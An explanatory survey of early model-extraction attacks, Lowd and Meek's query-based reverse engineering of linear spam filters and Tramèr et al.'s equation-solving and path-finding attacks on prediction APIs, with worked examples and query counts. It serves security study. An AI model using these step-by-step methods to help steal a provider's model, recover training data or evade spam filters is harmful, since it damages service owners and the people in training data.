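# Early attacks that reconstruct machine-learning models from queries: Lowd and Meek (2005) and Tramèr et al. (2016)

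## What can be learned about a hidden model by sending it inputs?

Model extraction is the reconstruction of a machine-learning model by someone who can only send it inputs and read its answers. The attacker cannot see the numbers stored inside the model, and tries to work out those numbers or build a copy that behaves the same way. Two papers established the subject. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studied spam filters that answer only yes or no. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) studied commercial prediction services, which charged per query and returned much more detailed answers.

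The models in both papers are mostly classifiers. A classifier is a function that takes a description of an object and returns one of a fixed set of classes. The description is a list of numbers or categories, called features. For an email filter, the features might be the number of times each of several words occurs. The classifier computes the class from the features using a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training algorithm sets the parameters by fitting the formula to examples with known classes. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the attacker doesn't know them. The model under attack is called the target model.

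### The kinds of model

A linear classifier multiplies each feature xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds the results, and returns the positive class when the sum w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d exceeds a threshold T. Suppose a spam filter has two features, the number of times "free" and "meeting" occur in a message, with weights 2 and −1 and a threshold of 3. A message with three occurrences of "free" and one of "meeting" has the sum 2·3 − 1 = 5, which exceeds 3, so the filter labels it spam. On a graph with one word count along each axis, the points whose sum is exactly 3 form a straight line, with spam on one side and legitimate mail on the other. This line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier's answer changes. With three features the boundary is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent.

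Binary logistic regression keeps the weighted sum and turns it into a probability. By convention the threshold moves to the other side of the comparison as b = −T, and the model returns

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−t), rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at t = 0. For the message above, w·x + b = 5 − 3 = 2, so the probability of spam is 0.881. The model predicts spam whenever the probability exceeds ½, which happens exactly when w·x + b > 0, so the decision boundary is the same straight line as before.

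For more than two classes there is softmax regression. Each class i has its own weights and its own b, which give a sum zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ, and the model assigns class i the probability

fᵢ(x) = e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + … + e^z_c),

where c is the number of classes. Sums of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability. The raw sums zᵢ go by the name of logits.

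In a neural network with one hidden layer, each of the h hidden units computes a weighted sum t of the features, plus a constant, and applies a fixed non-linear function to it. The h results then serve as the features of a softmax regression. The functions that matter here are the sigmoid, which maps t into the range from 0 to 1, tanh, which maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and ReLU (rectified linear unit), which is max(0, t). ReLU's graph is flat at zero for negative t and bends at t = 0 into a straight ramp. At t = 2 the three functions give 0.881, 0.964 and 2, and at t = −2 they give 0.119, −0.964 and 0. The hidden layer lets the decision boundary curve or turn corners, but adds parameters. With d features and c classes, a softmax regression has c(d + 1) parameters and a one-hidden-layer network has h(d + 1) + c(h + 1). On a census data set with 105 features and five classes, Tramèr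 and colleagues trained a regression with 530 parameters and a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 parameters.

A decision tree instead tests one feature at each internal node, and the result determines which branch the input follows, until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. All inputs that reach the same leaf get the same answer. Tramèr and colleagues draw a small example with the features Size and Color. The root tests color and sends yellow and orange objects straight to a leaf. Red, blue and green objects go to one leaf if their size is 40 or less and to another if it is above 60. If their size is in between, a second color test picks one of three leaves. Changing Size from 50 to 55 therefore never changes the answer, but changing it from 60 to 61 sends a red, blue or green object to a different leaf, which may change the answer.

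### Labels and confidence scores

Security researchers call the attacker's position query access. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines it as the ability to submit queries to a model and receive predictions, which may be labels or confidences. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish direct queries, in which the attacker sets the feature values, from indirect queries, in which the attacker submits a raw object, such as the text of an email, and the service computes the features by a procedure the attacker may not know.

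How much a query reveals depends largely on what the service returns. A label-only query returns only the predicted class. Learning theorists call this a membership query because the answer shows whether an input belongs to a set. Many services also return confidence scores, the probabilities that the model assigns to the classes. In 2016 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned these scores to high precision because honest customers often want to know how certain a prediction is.

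In the toy filter, a score reveals more about the parameters than a label does. Suppose an attacker knows that the target is a logistic regression with two features, but not its parameters w₁, w₂ and b, and sends a message with word counts 3 and 1. If the answer is the label "spam", the attacker learns that 3w₁ + w₂ + b > 0. The triple (w₁, w₂, b), viewed as a point in space, could then be anywhere on one side of a plane. If the answer is the score 0.881, the attacker can undo the sigmoid, ln(0.881/0.119) ≈ 2, and learns that 3w₁ + w₂ + b = 2, so the triple must lie on one particular plane (up to rounding).

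A membership query returns one bit of information, as Angluin (1988) observed in *Queries and Concept Learning*. A probability with five decimal places, the precision that BigML offered, can take about 100,000 values, so it carries at most about 17 bits. How much of that information an attacker gets depends on the model. A decision tree with 26 leaves can return at most 26 different answers, however many decimals each one has. An attacker can use a leaf's score to recognise the leaf, but not as an equation to solve for the tree's parameters.

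### What counts as a copy

Often, no number of queries can recover the target's parameters exactly. For example, doubling the toy filter's weights to 4 and −2 and its threshold to 6 changes no message's label. Lowd and Meek point out that multiplying a linear classifier's weights and threshold by any positive number leaves the boundary where it was, so labels can determine these parameters only up to scale.

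Confidence scores remove this particular ambiguity, since the doubled logistic model would give the message above a score of 0.982 instead of 0.881, but other ambiguities remain. Adding the same constant to every bᵢ in a softmax regression changes no probability, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. ReLU networks allow more changes of this kind, as *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) explains. The network computes the same function if one multiplies a unit's incoming weights and bias by some c > 0 and divides its outgoing weights by c, lists the units in another order, or adds a unit that never contributes to the output. NIST cites this paper as having shown that exact extraction of machine-learning models is impossible, which is too broad. Jagielski and colleagues make that claim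 for many classes of neural network, but if a model returns the bare sum w·x + b, its outputs determine every parameter.

The strongest goal that makes sense for all these models is therefore a functionally equivalent copy, one that gives the same output as the target on every possible input, even if its parameters differ. Equivalence depends on what counts as output, so the doubled filter is functionally equivalent to the original if the filter returns labels, but not if it returns scores. *Navigating the Deep* (2025), on extracting deep networks, still uses this goal but allows for numerical error. The copy's output should lie within a relative error ε of the target's with probability at least 1 − δ.

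Checking equivalence is another matter. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two neural networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, even with both sets of weights in hand, so no efficient method is likely to exist. In practice researchers test a sample of inputs and report fidelity, the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which copy and target agree. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares a model with the truth. If the target is right about 90% of messages, a copy that is right about all of them has a fidelity of only 90%, because it fails to reproduce the target's mistakes. (The vocabulary is not uniform: what Tramèr and colleagues call "extraction accuracy" is fidelity in this sense.)

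Their paper uses two error measures, which differ in where the inputs come from. Let f be the target and f̂ the copy, and let d(f(x), f̂(x)) be 0 when they predict the same class for x and 1 otherwise.

- Test error, R_test, is the average of d over a test set, that is, over data of the kind the target was built for.
- Uniform error, R_unif, is the average of d over inputs drawn uniformly from the whole feature space. The paper found 10,000 such inputs enough for a stable estimate.

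Fidelity is 1 minus the error in each case. Where scores are available, Tramèr and colleagues also compare the probabilities by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. The original logistic filter and its doubled version give the message above the same label, so d is 0, but the total variation distance between their probabilities is 0.101.

The two measures can differ widely, so a fidelity figure means little unless the input distribution is stated. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a classifier of clothing images on the target's answers, and the copies agreed with it on about 93% of test images but only about 60% of uniformly random inputs. Real images are a tiny fraction of all possible combinations of pixel values, and the copies had learned nothing that would determine their answers elsewhere. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that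 exploit explanations of a model's outputs, notes that a copy of a decision tree can have high fidelity on natural data and still miss whole branches that such data never reach. Agreement can also be higher on uniform inputs. For one spam-filtering tree, an extraction by Tramèr and colleagues reached 100% agreement on uniform inputs and 87.2% on test data, presumably because many real emails fall into leaves that random inputs seldom reach.

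### Motives and the price of a query

Tramèr and colleagues name three reasons to extract a model. The most obvious is to avoid fees. At the time, Google set a minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries to a customer's model, and on BigML 1,000 queries used at least 100 credits, worth between $0.10 and $5. An attacker who copies the model once can use the copy for free. A customer can also avoid fees by having the service train a model on a large data set and then extracting it, so that the provider never recovers the cost of training from later predictions.

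The second motive is to learn private facts about the people in the training data. Attacks that infer such facts tend to work better with the whole model than through queries, and some kinds of model store training examples among their parameters. The third motive is evasion. A spammer who knows the filter can write messages that get past it. NIST likewise describes extraction as often a step toward other attacks.

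Attackers with these different motives need different copies. Someone avoiding fees can use a copy that fails on random noise, as long as it agrees with the target on ordinary inputs. A spammer may need only the small part of the decision boundary near one message.

The number of queries matters to all of them. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) measures an attack's efficiency by this number because services charge by the query. A customer who expects to need 1,000 predictions gains nothing from an extraction that takes 5,000 queries. Sending many queries is also risky, since providers can cap them or look for suspicious ones. However, counts from different papers are hard to compare. *SoK* does not rank attacks across papers, because the precision of the answers, the attacker's extra data and the form of the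 copy tend to vary together.

### What learning theory already had

Theorists had studied learning from queries for two decades before Lowd and Meek. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) gave a learner random examples of a concept, drawn from an unknown distribution, and an oracle that reports whether an input of the learner's choice is an example. He called a class of concepts learnable if some algorithm, in a feasible number of steps, will very probably find a rule that is rarely wrong on that distribution, a definition that became known as probably approximately correct, or PAC, learning. Angluin then studied what a learner can do with queries alone, and required the learner to identify the concept exactly. She compared six types of query, the simplest of which is the membership query. A learner that chooses its own inputs can need far fewer of them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues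 give the example of finding a single cut-off point on a line to within an error ε, which takes on the order of 1/ε random labelled points but only about log(1/ε) queries by repeated halving, or roughly 1,000 against 10 when ε is 0.001.

Choosing the inputs does not always help, though. Angluin showed that if the hidden concept is a single string among all 2ⁿ strings of n bits, a learner with membership queries may need 2ⁿ − 1 of them, because each "no" eliminates just one candidate. Valiant had already noticed that if a cipher withstands an attacker who chooses the plaintexts, nobody can feasibly learn the function it computes.

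An attacker's situation differs somewhat from that of the learner in these theories. The attacker's oracle is a program, which, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues stress, will label meaningless inputs that would baffle a human annotator. It also applies a definite function, often of a known type, and may return scores where the theory allowed one bit. Lowd and Meek drew the contrast from the spammer's side. Their attacker assumes no distribution over inputs, does not need the entire decision boundary, and succeeds by finding a message that passes the filter with few changes to the one the spammer wanted to send.

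## How did Lowd and Meek recover a linear classifier from yes-or-no answers?

Lowd and Meek asked how many queries it takes to get past a filter cheaply, and called the task adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE. The attacker starts with one input that the target flags and one that it does not, and can send label-only queries with any feature values. The attacker also has a cost function, which measures how far an input falls short of the ideal. For a spammer the ideal, xᵃ, is the sales pitch as first written, and a linear cost function charges for each departure from it:

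a(x) = a₁|x₁ − x₁ᵃ| + … + aₙ|xₙ − xₙᵃ|.

Here aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. For example, removing the product's name from a message would have a higher cost than removing most other words. The task is to find the lowest-cost input that the target lets through, or one whose cost is at most k times the lowest. A class of classifiers is ACRE k-learnable if some algorithm always finds such an input with a number of queries that grows polynomially with the number of features and the number of digits needed to write down the classifier and the two starting inputs.

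Lowd and Meek recover the classifier's weights in order to evade it, and they do so only for continuous features. "The adversary's goal is not to perfectly model the classifier," they write. Later work on extraction tends to cite them for the weight recovery. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026), for example, credits them with recovering a linear classifier's parameters to within a factor of 1 + ε.

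Any such attacker will fail against some classifiers. If a filter lets exactly two messages through and the attacker already has the less useful one, finding the other is as hard as Angluin's search for a single hidden string. Linear classifiers are much easier to attack, and many spam filters in 2005 were linear.

### Continuous features

For example, a target classifier might flag x when 2x₁ − x₂ + 4x₃ > 3. The attacker knows that the classifier is linear and that it flags (2, 0, 1) but not (0, 0, 0).

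1. Start from the flagged input and change one feature at a time to its value in the unflagged input, with a query after each change. The target still flags (0, 0, 1), whose sum is 4. The second feature already matches. Changing the third gives (0, 0, 0), which passes. The last two inputs differ only in x₃, and the flagged one has the larger value, so w₃ must be positive. Lowd and Meek call such a pair a sign witness. Finding one takes at most n queries, because the answer has to change somewhere along the way.
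2. Set w₃ = 1, since labels leave the scale of the weights open.
3. Search for the boundary between the two inputs by halving the interval for x₃. The values 0.5 and 0.75 pass and 0.875 does not, and further halving closes in on 0.75. With w₃ = 1, the sum at (0, 0, 0.75) is 0.75, and this is the threshold.
4. Step one unit back from the boundary, to (0, 0, −0.25). In the attacker's units, the sum is now 1 short of the threshold.
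5. From this point, run one line search for each remaining feature. The answer changes when x₁ reaches 2, so two units of x₁ make up a shortfall of 1, and w₁ = 0.5. For x₂ the answer changes at −4, so w₂ = −0.25.

The attack returns the weights (0.5, −0.25, 1) and the threshold 0.75. These are the target's weights and threshold divided by four, so they give every input the same label as the target does. The fourth step makes the weights measurable. At the boundary, the slightest change in any feature can flip the answer, whatever its weight, but at a known distance from the boundary, the size of the change needed to flip the answer reveals the weight.

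A feature with zero weight would keep a line search going forever. The algorithm therefore needs a number δ such that no non-zero weight is smaller than δ times another. Before each search, it moves the feature by 1/δ in both directions. If both inputs get the same label, it sets the weight to zero; otherwise, the labels show which way to search. In the example, δ could be 0.1, and the attacker would try x₁ = 10 and x₁ = −10.

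In practice the third step ends only near the boundary, and each line search stops at a finite precision. Lowd and Meek keep each error within a factor of 1 + ε/4, so the combined error stays below a factor of 1 + ε (for ε < 8). By their Theorem 5.1, an attacker who has δ and the two starting inputs can find every weight of a continuous linear classifier within a factor of 1 + ε using polynomially many queries. Because the line searches work by repeated halving, the number of queries per feature grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

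An attacker who knows the number of digits s in the classifier's encoding can recover the weights exactly, up to a common scale. Every non-zero parameter has a magnitude between 2⁻ˢ and 2ˢ, so setting ε = δ = 2⁻²ˢ leaves only one possible value for each weight. The number of halvings grows in proportion to s, so the query count is still polynomial.

With a linear classifier and a linear cost, the lowest-cost way past the filter is to change only the feature with the largest ratio of weight to cost, |wᵢ|/aᵢ. Suppose the spammer's ideal is the flagged input (2, 0, 1), whose sum of 8 is 5 too high. If every feature costs 1 per unit, lowering x₃ by 1.25 is enough, while changing x₁ alone would cost 2.5 and changing x₂ alone would cost 5. If x₃ costs 4 per unit, x₁ becomes the best choice. Lowd and Meek prove, as their Theorem 5.2, that when the features are continuous and the cost is linear,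 an attacker can always get past a linear classifier at no more than 1 + ε times the lowest cost, using polynomially many queries. The attacker doesn't need to know δ here and can use the smallest ratio between two feature costs instead, because a feature whose weight falls below that limit cannot be the best one to change.

The example also shows how much the algorithm assumes. It queried x₂ = −4, and no email contains a word minus four times.

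### Yes-or-no features

Many spam filters record only whether a word occurs, so there is no range of values to halve. A feature with a small weight changes the answer only if the other features bring the sum almost exactly to the threshold. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a given feature has a sign witness is NP-complete, so an efficient method for it would also give efficient methods for every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

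The proof starts from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of integers add up to a target number. Take the integers 3, 5 and 9 and the target 12. Build a classifier with threshold 12 and four yes-or-no features, with weights 3, 5, 9 and 0.5. The last feature can change the answer only if the others sum to more than 11.5 but no more than 12. Since their weights are integers, they must sum to exactly 12, which they do when the first and third features are on. If the target and threshold are 10 instead, no subset works, and the last feature never changes the answer. A method for finding sign witnesses would therefore solve subset sum. The weights in this construction are known, so the difficulty is computational and would remain even for an attacker who had already stolen the model.

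An attacker doesn't need this knowledge, since a feature that never changes the answer is no use for evasion. Lowd and Meek's second algorithm improves a message directly, without estimating the weights. It assumes that every change to the ideal message is equally undesirable to the attacker, so it tries to make as few changes as possible. It starts from the unflagged message and lists the features that differ from the ideal one. It then undoes any single change, or replaces any two changes with one new change, if the message still passes. Each success leaves one fewer change, and the algorithm stops when neither move works.

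The result costs at most twice the minimum. To see why, suppose the ideal message scores G too high and the best solution uses m changes, so that at least one of them lowers the score by G/m or more. Suppose the algorithm has stopped with more than 2m changes. None of these is superfluous, so leaving out any one of them lowers the score by less than G in total. At least 2m changes remain, and if they are grouped into pairs, some pair must contribute less than G/m. The algorithm could have replaced that pair with the best solution's strongest change, so it would not have stopped. (The full proof also deals with changes that the two solutions share.)

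The algorithm can still stop before it finds the smallest set of changes. If the message scores 6 too high and the algorithm has three changes that each lower the score by 2, it cannot drop any of them, and replacing two of them with one that lowers the score by 3 gives a total reduction of only 5. Two changes that each lower the score by 3 would have been enough, so the attacker makes 50% more changes than necessary.

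### The spam experiment

Lowd and Meek tested this second algorithm on two filters they had trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. The filters had almost 290,000 yes-or-no features. One was a naive Bayes model, which derives each word's weight from how often the word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and the other was a maximum entropy model, another name for logistic regression. Both wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate mail. The simulated spammer did not know the full list of features and worked from one of three word lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training data, or 1,000 random English words from the filter. Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each filter and list, starting each run from one spam message and one legitimate one.

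| Word list | Filter | Median words changed | Median cost relative to minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Common | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Common | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Random | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
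| Random | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The median cost was thus 10.5% to 16.7% above the minimum. In the worst run it was 50% above, half the excess the theorem allows. With the short word lists, the attack took about a tenth as many queries, and the spammer needed only a few more words. These figures exclude the 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and the 27.6% against maximum entropy that could not start because the attacker found no sign witness. In those runs, swapping words in the message body never changed the label. Lowd and Meek suggest that a real spammer could also alter the subject line or begin with another pair of messages.

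The experiment is good evidence that evasion works, but it provides no evidence about reconstruction, because it tested an algorithm that never estimates the classifier's weights and did not include the one that does.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek used the same data to look for words that would disguise many messages instead of one. Their simplest active attack finds a message that the filter only just flags, adds dictionary words to it one at a time, and keeps each word that gets the message through. In effect, this reveals only the signs of the weights. With about 4,300 queries, the attack found words so effective that adding 20 of them would get half of all blocked spam past the maximum entropy filter. A second attack also ranked the words by weight, which reduced the number needed to nine but took about 69,000 queries. The only effective defence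 they found was to keep training the filter on new mail. After they trained it on messages containing the added words, it blocked about as much spam as before. Both attacks depend on the filter staying the same while they run, and a spam filter may not stay the same for long.

### Evasion without the boundary

For continuous features, Lowd and Meek evaded the filter by first recovering its weights. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012) showed in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* that evasion doesn't require this step. Their result covers any classifier whose flagged or unflagged inputs form a convex set, one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Examples include linear classifiers and detectors that flag everything outside a sphere.

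The method is simplest when the flagged set is convex. The attacker picks a cost C and queries the inputs that differ from the ideal in just one feature, changed up or down by enough to cost C, which makes 2D queries for D features. If the target flags all of them, convexity implies that it flags everything that costs C or less, so the minimum cost of an input that passes is above C. If any of them passes, the minimum is at most C. In the earlier example, with the ideal at (2, 0, 1) and equal costs per unit of change, all six inputs at cost 1 are flagged, but at cost 2 the input (2, 0, −1) passes. The minimum therefore lies between 1 and 2, and the attacker can close in on 1.25 by repeating the test at intermediate costs, without ever learning w₁ or w₂.

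If narrowing the range takes L rounds, this search needs on the order of L·D queries, the same as Lowd and Meek's reconstruction. A refined version by Nelson and colleagues, which explores one direction in depth before checking the others, needs on the order of L + (√L)·D. For 100 features and 16 rounds, that is 416 queries instead of 1,600, ignoring constant factors. If cost is instead measured as straight-line distance and the flagged set is convex, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of features.

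In the position paper *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues say that reconstructing a linear classifier takes as many queries as evading it. This can only be roughly true, because fixing D weights to L binary digits each takes about L·D yes-or-no answers, however well the attacker chooses the questions, and the refined search for evasion needs fewer. The difference is far larger for convex sets in general, where reconstructing the boundary can take exponentially many queries.

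### Copying a model from labels

Someone who wants free predictions does need a copy of the model. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues ran the reconstruction attack on two-class logistic regressions that had between 2 and 112 features and returned only labels. The attack took about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most. This is 50 queries per parameter, 50 times as many as they needed when the target returned confidence scores. Each label supplies at most one bit, so 50 labels can determine a weight to at most about 15 decimal places.

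Tramèr et al. compared Lowd and Meek's method with retraining, in which the attacker fits a new model to the target's answers. The simplest version queries random inputs. A second uses line searches to find inputs near the target's boundary and trains on those. The third, adaptive retraining, works in rounds: the attacker trains a first copy on random inputs, queries new inputs along the copy's own boundary, where its predictions are least certain, and trains again. With 827 queries on average, adaptive retraining produced copies that agreed with the target on over 99% of tested inputs. It was more accurate than Lowd and Meek's method with few queries, but their method gave clearly lower error once there were enough queries for a line search in every dimension.

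A general reason to expect retraining to work is that the owner obtained the target by running a learning algorithm on data, and the attacker can run the same kind of algorithm on the target's answers. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, prove that if a class of classifiers is efficiently learnable, an attacker can efficiently copy any member of it to arbitrary precision, measured on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the attacker's sample.

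A single wrong label sends a line search into the wrong half of the interval. Lowd and Meek left noisy classifiers as an open question. Chandrasekaran and colleagues later extracted linear classifiers from labels with an algorithm that tracks the set of weight vectors still consistent with the answers and chooses queries to shrink it. On the data set with the most features that they tried, 900 queries brought the recovered weight vector to within 10⁻⁴ of the target's. Algorithms of this kind also work when the target flips a small share of its labels at random, though they need moderately more queries. Switching at random between two different classifiers is a better defense than flipping labels. Vorobeychik and Li show that if the two disagree on 10% of inputs and the defender uses each half the time, even the best copy will be wrong 5% of the time. But two classifiers can disagree often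 only if at least one of them is often wrong.

Lowd and Meek's attack has two further limits. First, the attacker must be able to set each feature separately. Many services convert a categorical input, such as a person's occupation, into a group of yes-or-no features of which exactly one is on, so a line search can't change one feature alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that adaptive retraining worked about as well on linear models under this restriction as without it. Second, Lowd and Meek's attack works only for two classes. Xiao, Stibor and Eckert (2012), in *Evasion Attack of Multi-Class Linear Classifiers*, extended evasion to more classes, but Tramèr and colleagues had to rely on retraining to copy such models from labels.

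Adaptive retraining again worked best for softmax regressions. With 100 queries per parameter (26,000 on average and 65,000 for the largest model), the copies agreed with their targets on more than 99.9% of inputs. Retraining on line-search points was no better than retraining on random ones, possibly because the searches were spread over several boundaries. Adaptive retraining also worked on support vector machines with a radial basis function kernel, which are two-class models with curved boundaries. It reached over 99% agreement with 2,050 queries on average. Tramèr and colleagues did not try to extract decision trees from labels. They expected retraining to work poorly there because tree-learning algorithms choose their splits greedily.

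Neural networks with one hidden layer were harder. Choosing the queries adaptively gave little advantage over random inputs. With 108,200 queries per network, again 100 per parameter, the copies agreed with the originals on 99.16% of test data and 98.24% of uniform inputs. That many queries would have cost about $54 at Google's minimum price at the time, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that a larger query budget would save an attacker money compared with paying for predictions. Attacks that solve for a network's weights from labels alone, instead of retraining, did not appear until 2024.

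## How did Tramèr and colleagues recover models from confidence scores?

Tramèr and colleagues used what they called an equation-solving attack. Each query and its confidence scores form equations in which the model's parameters are the unknowns, so an attacker can often calculate the parameters using about one query for each. An attacker who sees only labels has to search for each weight by repeated halving. The equation-solving attack works on models that compute their scores from the input by a smooth formula. Decision trees don't do this, so Tramèr and colleagues used a separate attack for them.

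### Logistic regression

For a binary logistic regression, undoing the sigmoid turns each score f(x) into a linear equation in w and b:

w·x + b = ln( f(x) / (1 − f(x)) ).

With d features there are d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 independent equations determine them.

Suppose the hidden parameters are w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5, and the attacker sends three inputs.

| Query | Score | Equation |
|---|---|---|
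| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | b = 0.500 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | w₁ + b = 2.499 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | w₂ + b = −0.500 |

Subtraction gives w₁ = 1.999 and w₂ = −1.000. The queries (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) would not have been enough, because w₂ drops out of all three equations. The attacker can draw inputs at random, which almost never causes this problem. Since no query depends on an earlier answer, the attacker can send them all in one batch.

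If the service rounds its scores to two decimals, the attacker receives 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, which give w ≈ (1.95, −0.98) and b ≈ 0.49. All three parameters are about 2% too small in magnitude. Because they shrink by nearly the same proportion, the decision boundary hardly moves, and it crosses the x₁ axis at −0.2507 instead of −0.25. Rounding does more damage when a score is close to 0 or 1. A rounded score of 0.50 means the weighted sum is between −0.02 and 0.02, but a rounded score of 0.99 means only that it is between 4.18 and 5.29. The attacker should therefore prefer inputs near the boundary when scores are rounded.

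Tramèr and colleagues extracted a logistic regression from each of their two-class data sets with exactly d + 1 queries, which came to 41 on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the targets on every input tested, and their probabilities differed by less than 10⁻⁹ in total variation distance. At Google's minimum price, each attack would have cost less than $0.10. The cost depends on the number of features, not on the amount of training data.

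### Softmax models and neural networks

With c classes, each query returns c scores, which give c equations, one of them redundant because the probabilities add up to 1. The unknowns now appear inside a sum of exponentials, so the equations are not linear, and Tramèr and colleagues solved them numerically. Their program starts with a guess at the parameters, computes the scores it would produce for the queried inputs, uses a loss function to measure how far these are from the target's scores, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. Ordinary training works in much the same way, except that it fits the labels of examples rather than a target model's probabilities. For a softmax regression with a small penalty on large weights, the loss is strongly convex, so it has a single lowest point, which a suitable descent method will reach.

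A neural network offers no such guarantee, because its loss is not convex. Swapping two hidden units in a perfect copy gives another perfect copy with different parameters. Halfway between these two sets of parameters, the two units are identical, and the network will usually fit worse. A convex loss could not be higher there than at both ends. The network's loss can therefore have local minima, where every small adjustment makes the fit worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. If the descent stops at one of these, the copy will not quite match the target.

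The table shows results for models that predict race (five classes) from the Adult census data. The one-vs-rest model is a variant of softmax regression that trains a separate logistic regression for each class and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.

| Model | Unknowns | Queries | Agreement on test data | Agreement on uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 530 | 265 | 99.96% | 99.75% |
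| Softmax | 530 | 530 | 100% | 100% |
| One-vs-rest | 530 | 265 | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| One-vs-rest | 530 | 530 | 100% | 100% |
| Neural network | 2,225 | 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| Neural network | 2,225 | 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| Neural network | 2,225 | 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| Neural network | 2,225 | 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

Solving for the regressions took about three seconds on a laptop, and solving for the networks took between one and a half minutes and a little over three minutes. Across all the multi-class data sets, one query per parameter, or 260 on average, was enough to extract the regressions perfectly. The networks needed about five queries per parameter, or 5,410 on average, for the copies to agree with them on more than 99.9% of inputs. With 54,100 queries on average, the copies agreed with the networks on every input tested.

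Tramèr and colleagues wrote that the multi-class equations have no analytic solution. For softmax regression, though, a logarithm makes them linear. The ratio of two classes' probabilities no longer contains the shared denominator, so

ln( fᵢ(x) / fⱼ(x) ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·x + (bᵢ − bⱼ).

For example, logits of 2 and 0 gave the probabilities 0.665 and 0.090, and ln(0.665/0.090) is 2.0, the difference between the logits. With precise scores, d + 1 independent queries therefore determine every difference between the classes' parameters. An attacker needs only these differences, because they determine the probabilities. For the Adult model this would take 106 queries, a fifth of the 530 in the table. The shortcut fails for one-vs-rest models, because their ratios still contain sigmoids, and for neural networks, because the attacker does not know the outputs of the hidden units.

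It helps to know what kind of model the target is. When Tramèr and colleagues fitted a network with 1,000 hidden units to the same softmax regression using 5,300 queries, the copy agreed with the target on 99.5% of labels, but its probabilities were off by about 10⁻², compared with less than 10⁻⁷ for a copy of the right type. An attacker who is unsure of the type can fit several kinds of model to the same answers and keep whichever best predicts answers held back for testing.

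Recovering a model's parameters can also reveal its training data. Kernel logistic regression stores training examples among its parameters. Tramèr and colleagues solved for all the unknowns of such a model, built on 20 images of handwritten digits, and the solution revealed information about individual images.

An extracted copy can also reduce the number of queries that other privacy attacks need. An earlier attack on a softmax model that recognised 40 people's faces needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one recognisable face, or some 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues extracted an approximate copy with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed all 40 faces from it without querying the original model again. The faces looked the same as those reconstructed from the original model.

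### Decision trees

A decision tree's confidence scores help the attacker tell its leaves apart, though they don't provide equations to solve. The path-finding attack uses the predicted class and score together as the leaf's identifier.

The small tree from earlier has the features Color and Size, which here ranges from 0 to 100. It tests Color at the root and then splits red, blue and green objects at sizes 40 and 60. The attack on this tree could run as follows.

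1. Query a red object of size 50 and note the identifier of its leaf.
2. Change the size to 0 and then to 100. Both answers have new identifiers, so the tree must test Size somewhere on the way to this leaf. Repeated halving finds the changes at 40 and 60, and the leaf therefore covers sizes above 40 and up to 60.
3. Go back to size 50 and try each of the other colors. Blue and green lead to two new leaves, and yellow and orange share a third. The original leaf therefore holds only red objects.
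4. Put one input for each new leaf in a queue, here red objects of sizes 40 and 100 and a blue, a green and a yellow object of size 50.
5. Take the next input from the queue and repeat the procedure, skipping leaves already explored. When the queue is empty, the attacker has the exact conditions for all six leaves.

The second step relies on unique identifiers. The inputs that reach a leaf fall within a range for each numeric feature, so if sizes 0 and 100 lead to the same leaf, every size in between does too. This inference can fail if two leaves share an identifier. Suppose the leaves for small and large objects had the same class and score, and the attacker started with a red object of size 30. Sizes 0 and 100 would return the same answer, so the attacker would conclude that size is irrelevant and miss the three leaves between 40 and 60.

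A second version of the attack works down from the root and uses incomplete inputs, which BigML accepted. If an input lacked a feature that the tree needed, BigML stopped at that node and returned the node's own prediction and confidence. An empty input therefore returns the root's identifier. In the example, adding only a size changes nothing, but adding only a color moves the input to another node, so the root tests Color. The attacker then finds out which colors lead to which branch and repeats the process one level down. BigML made this easier by also returning a list of the features in the input and on the path, including the one the tree tests next.

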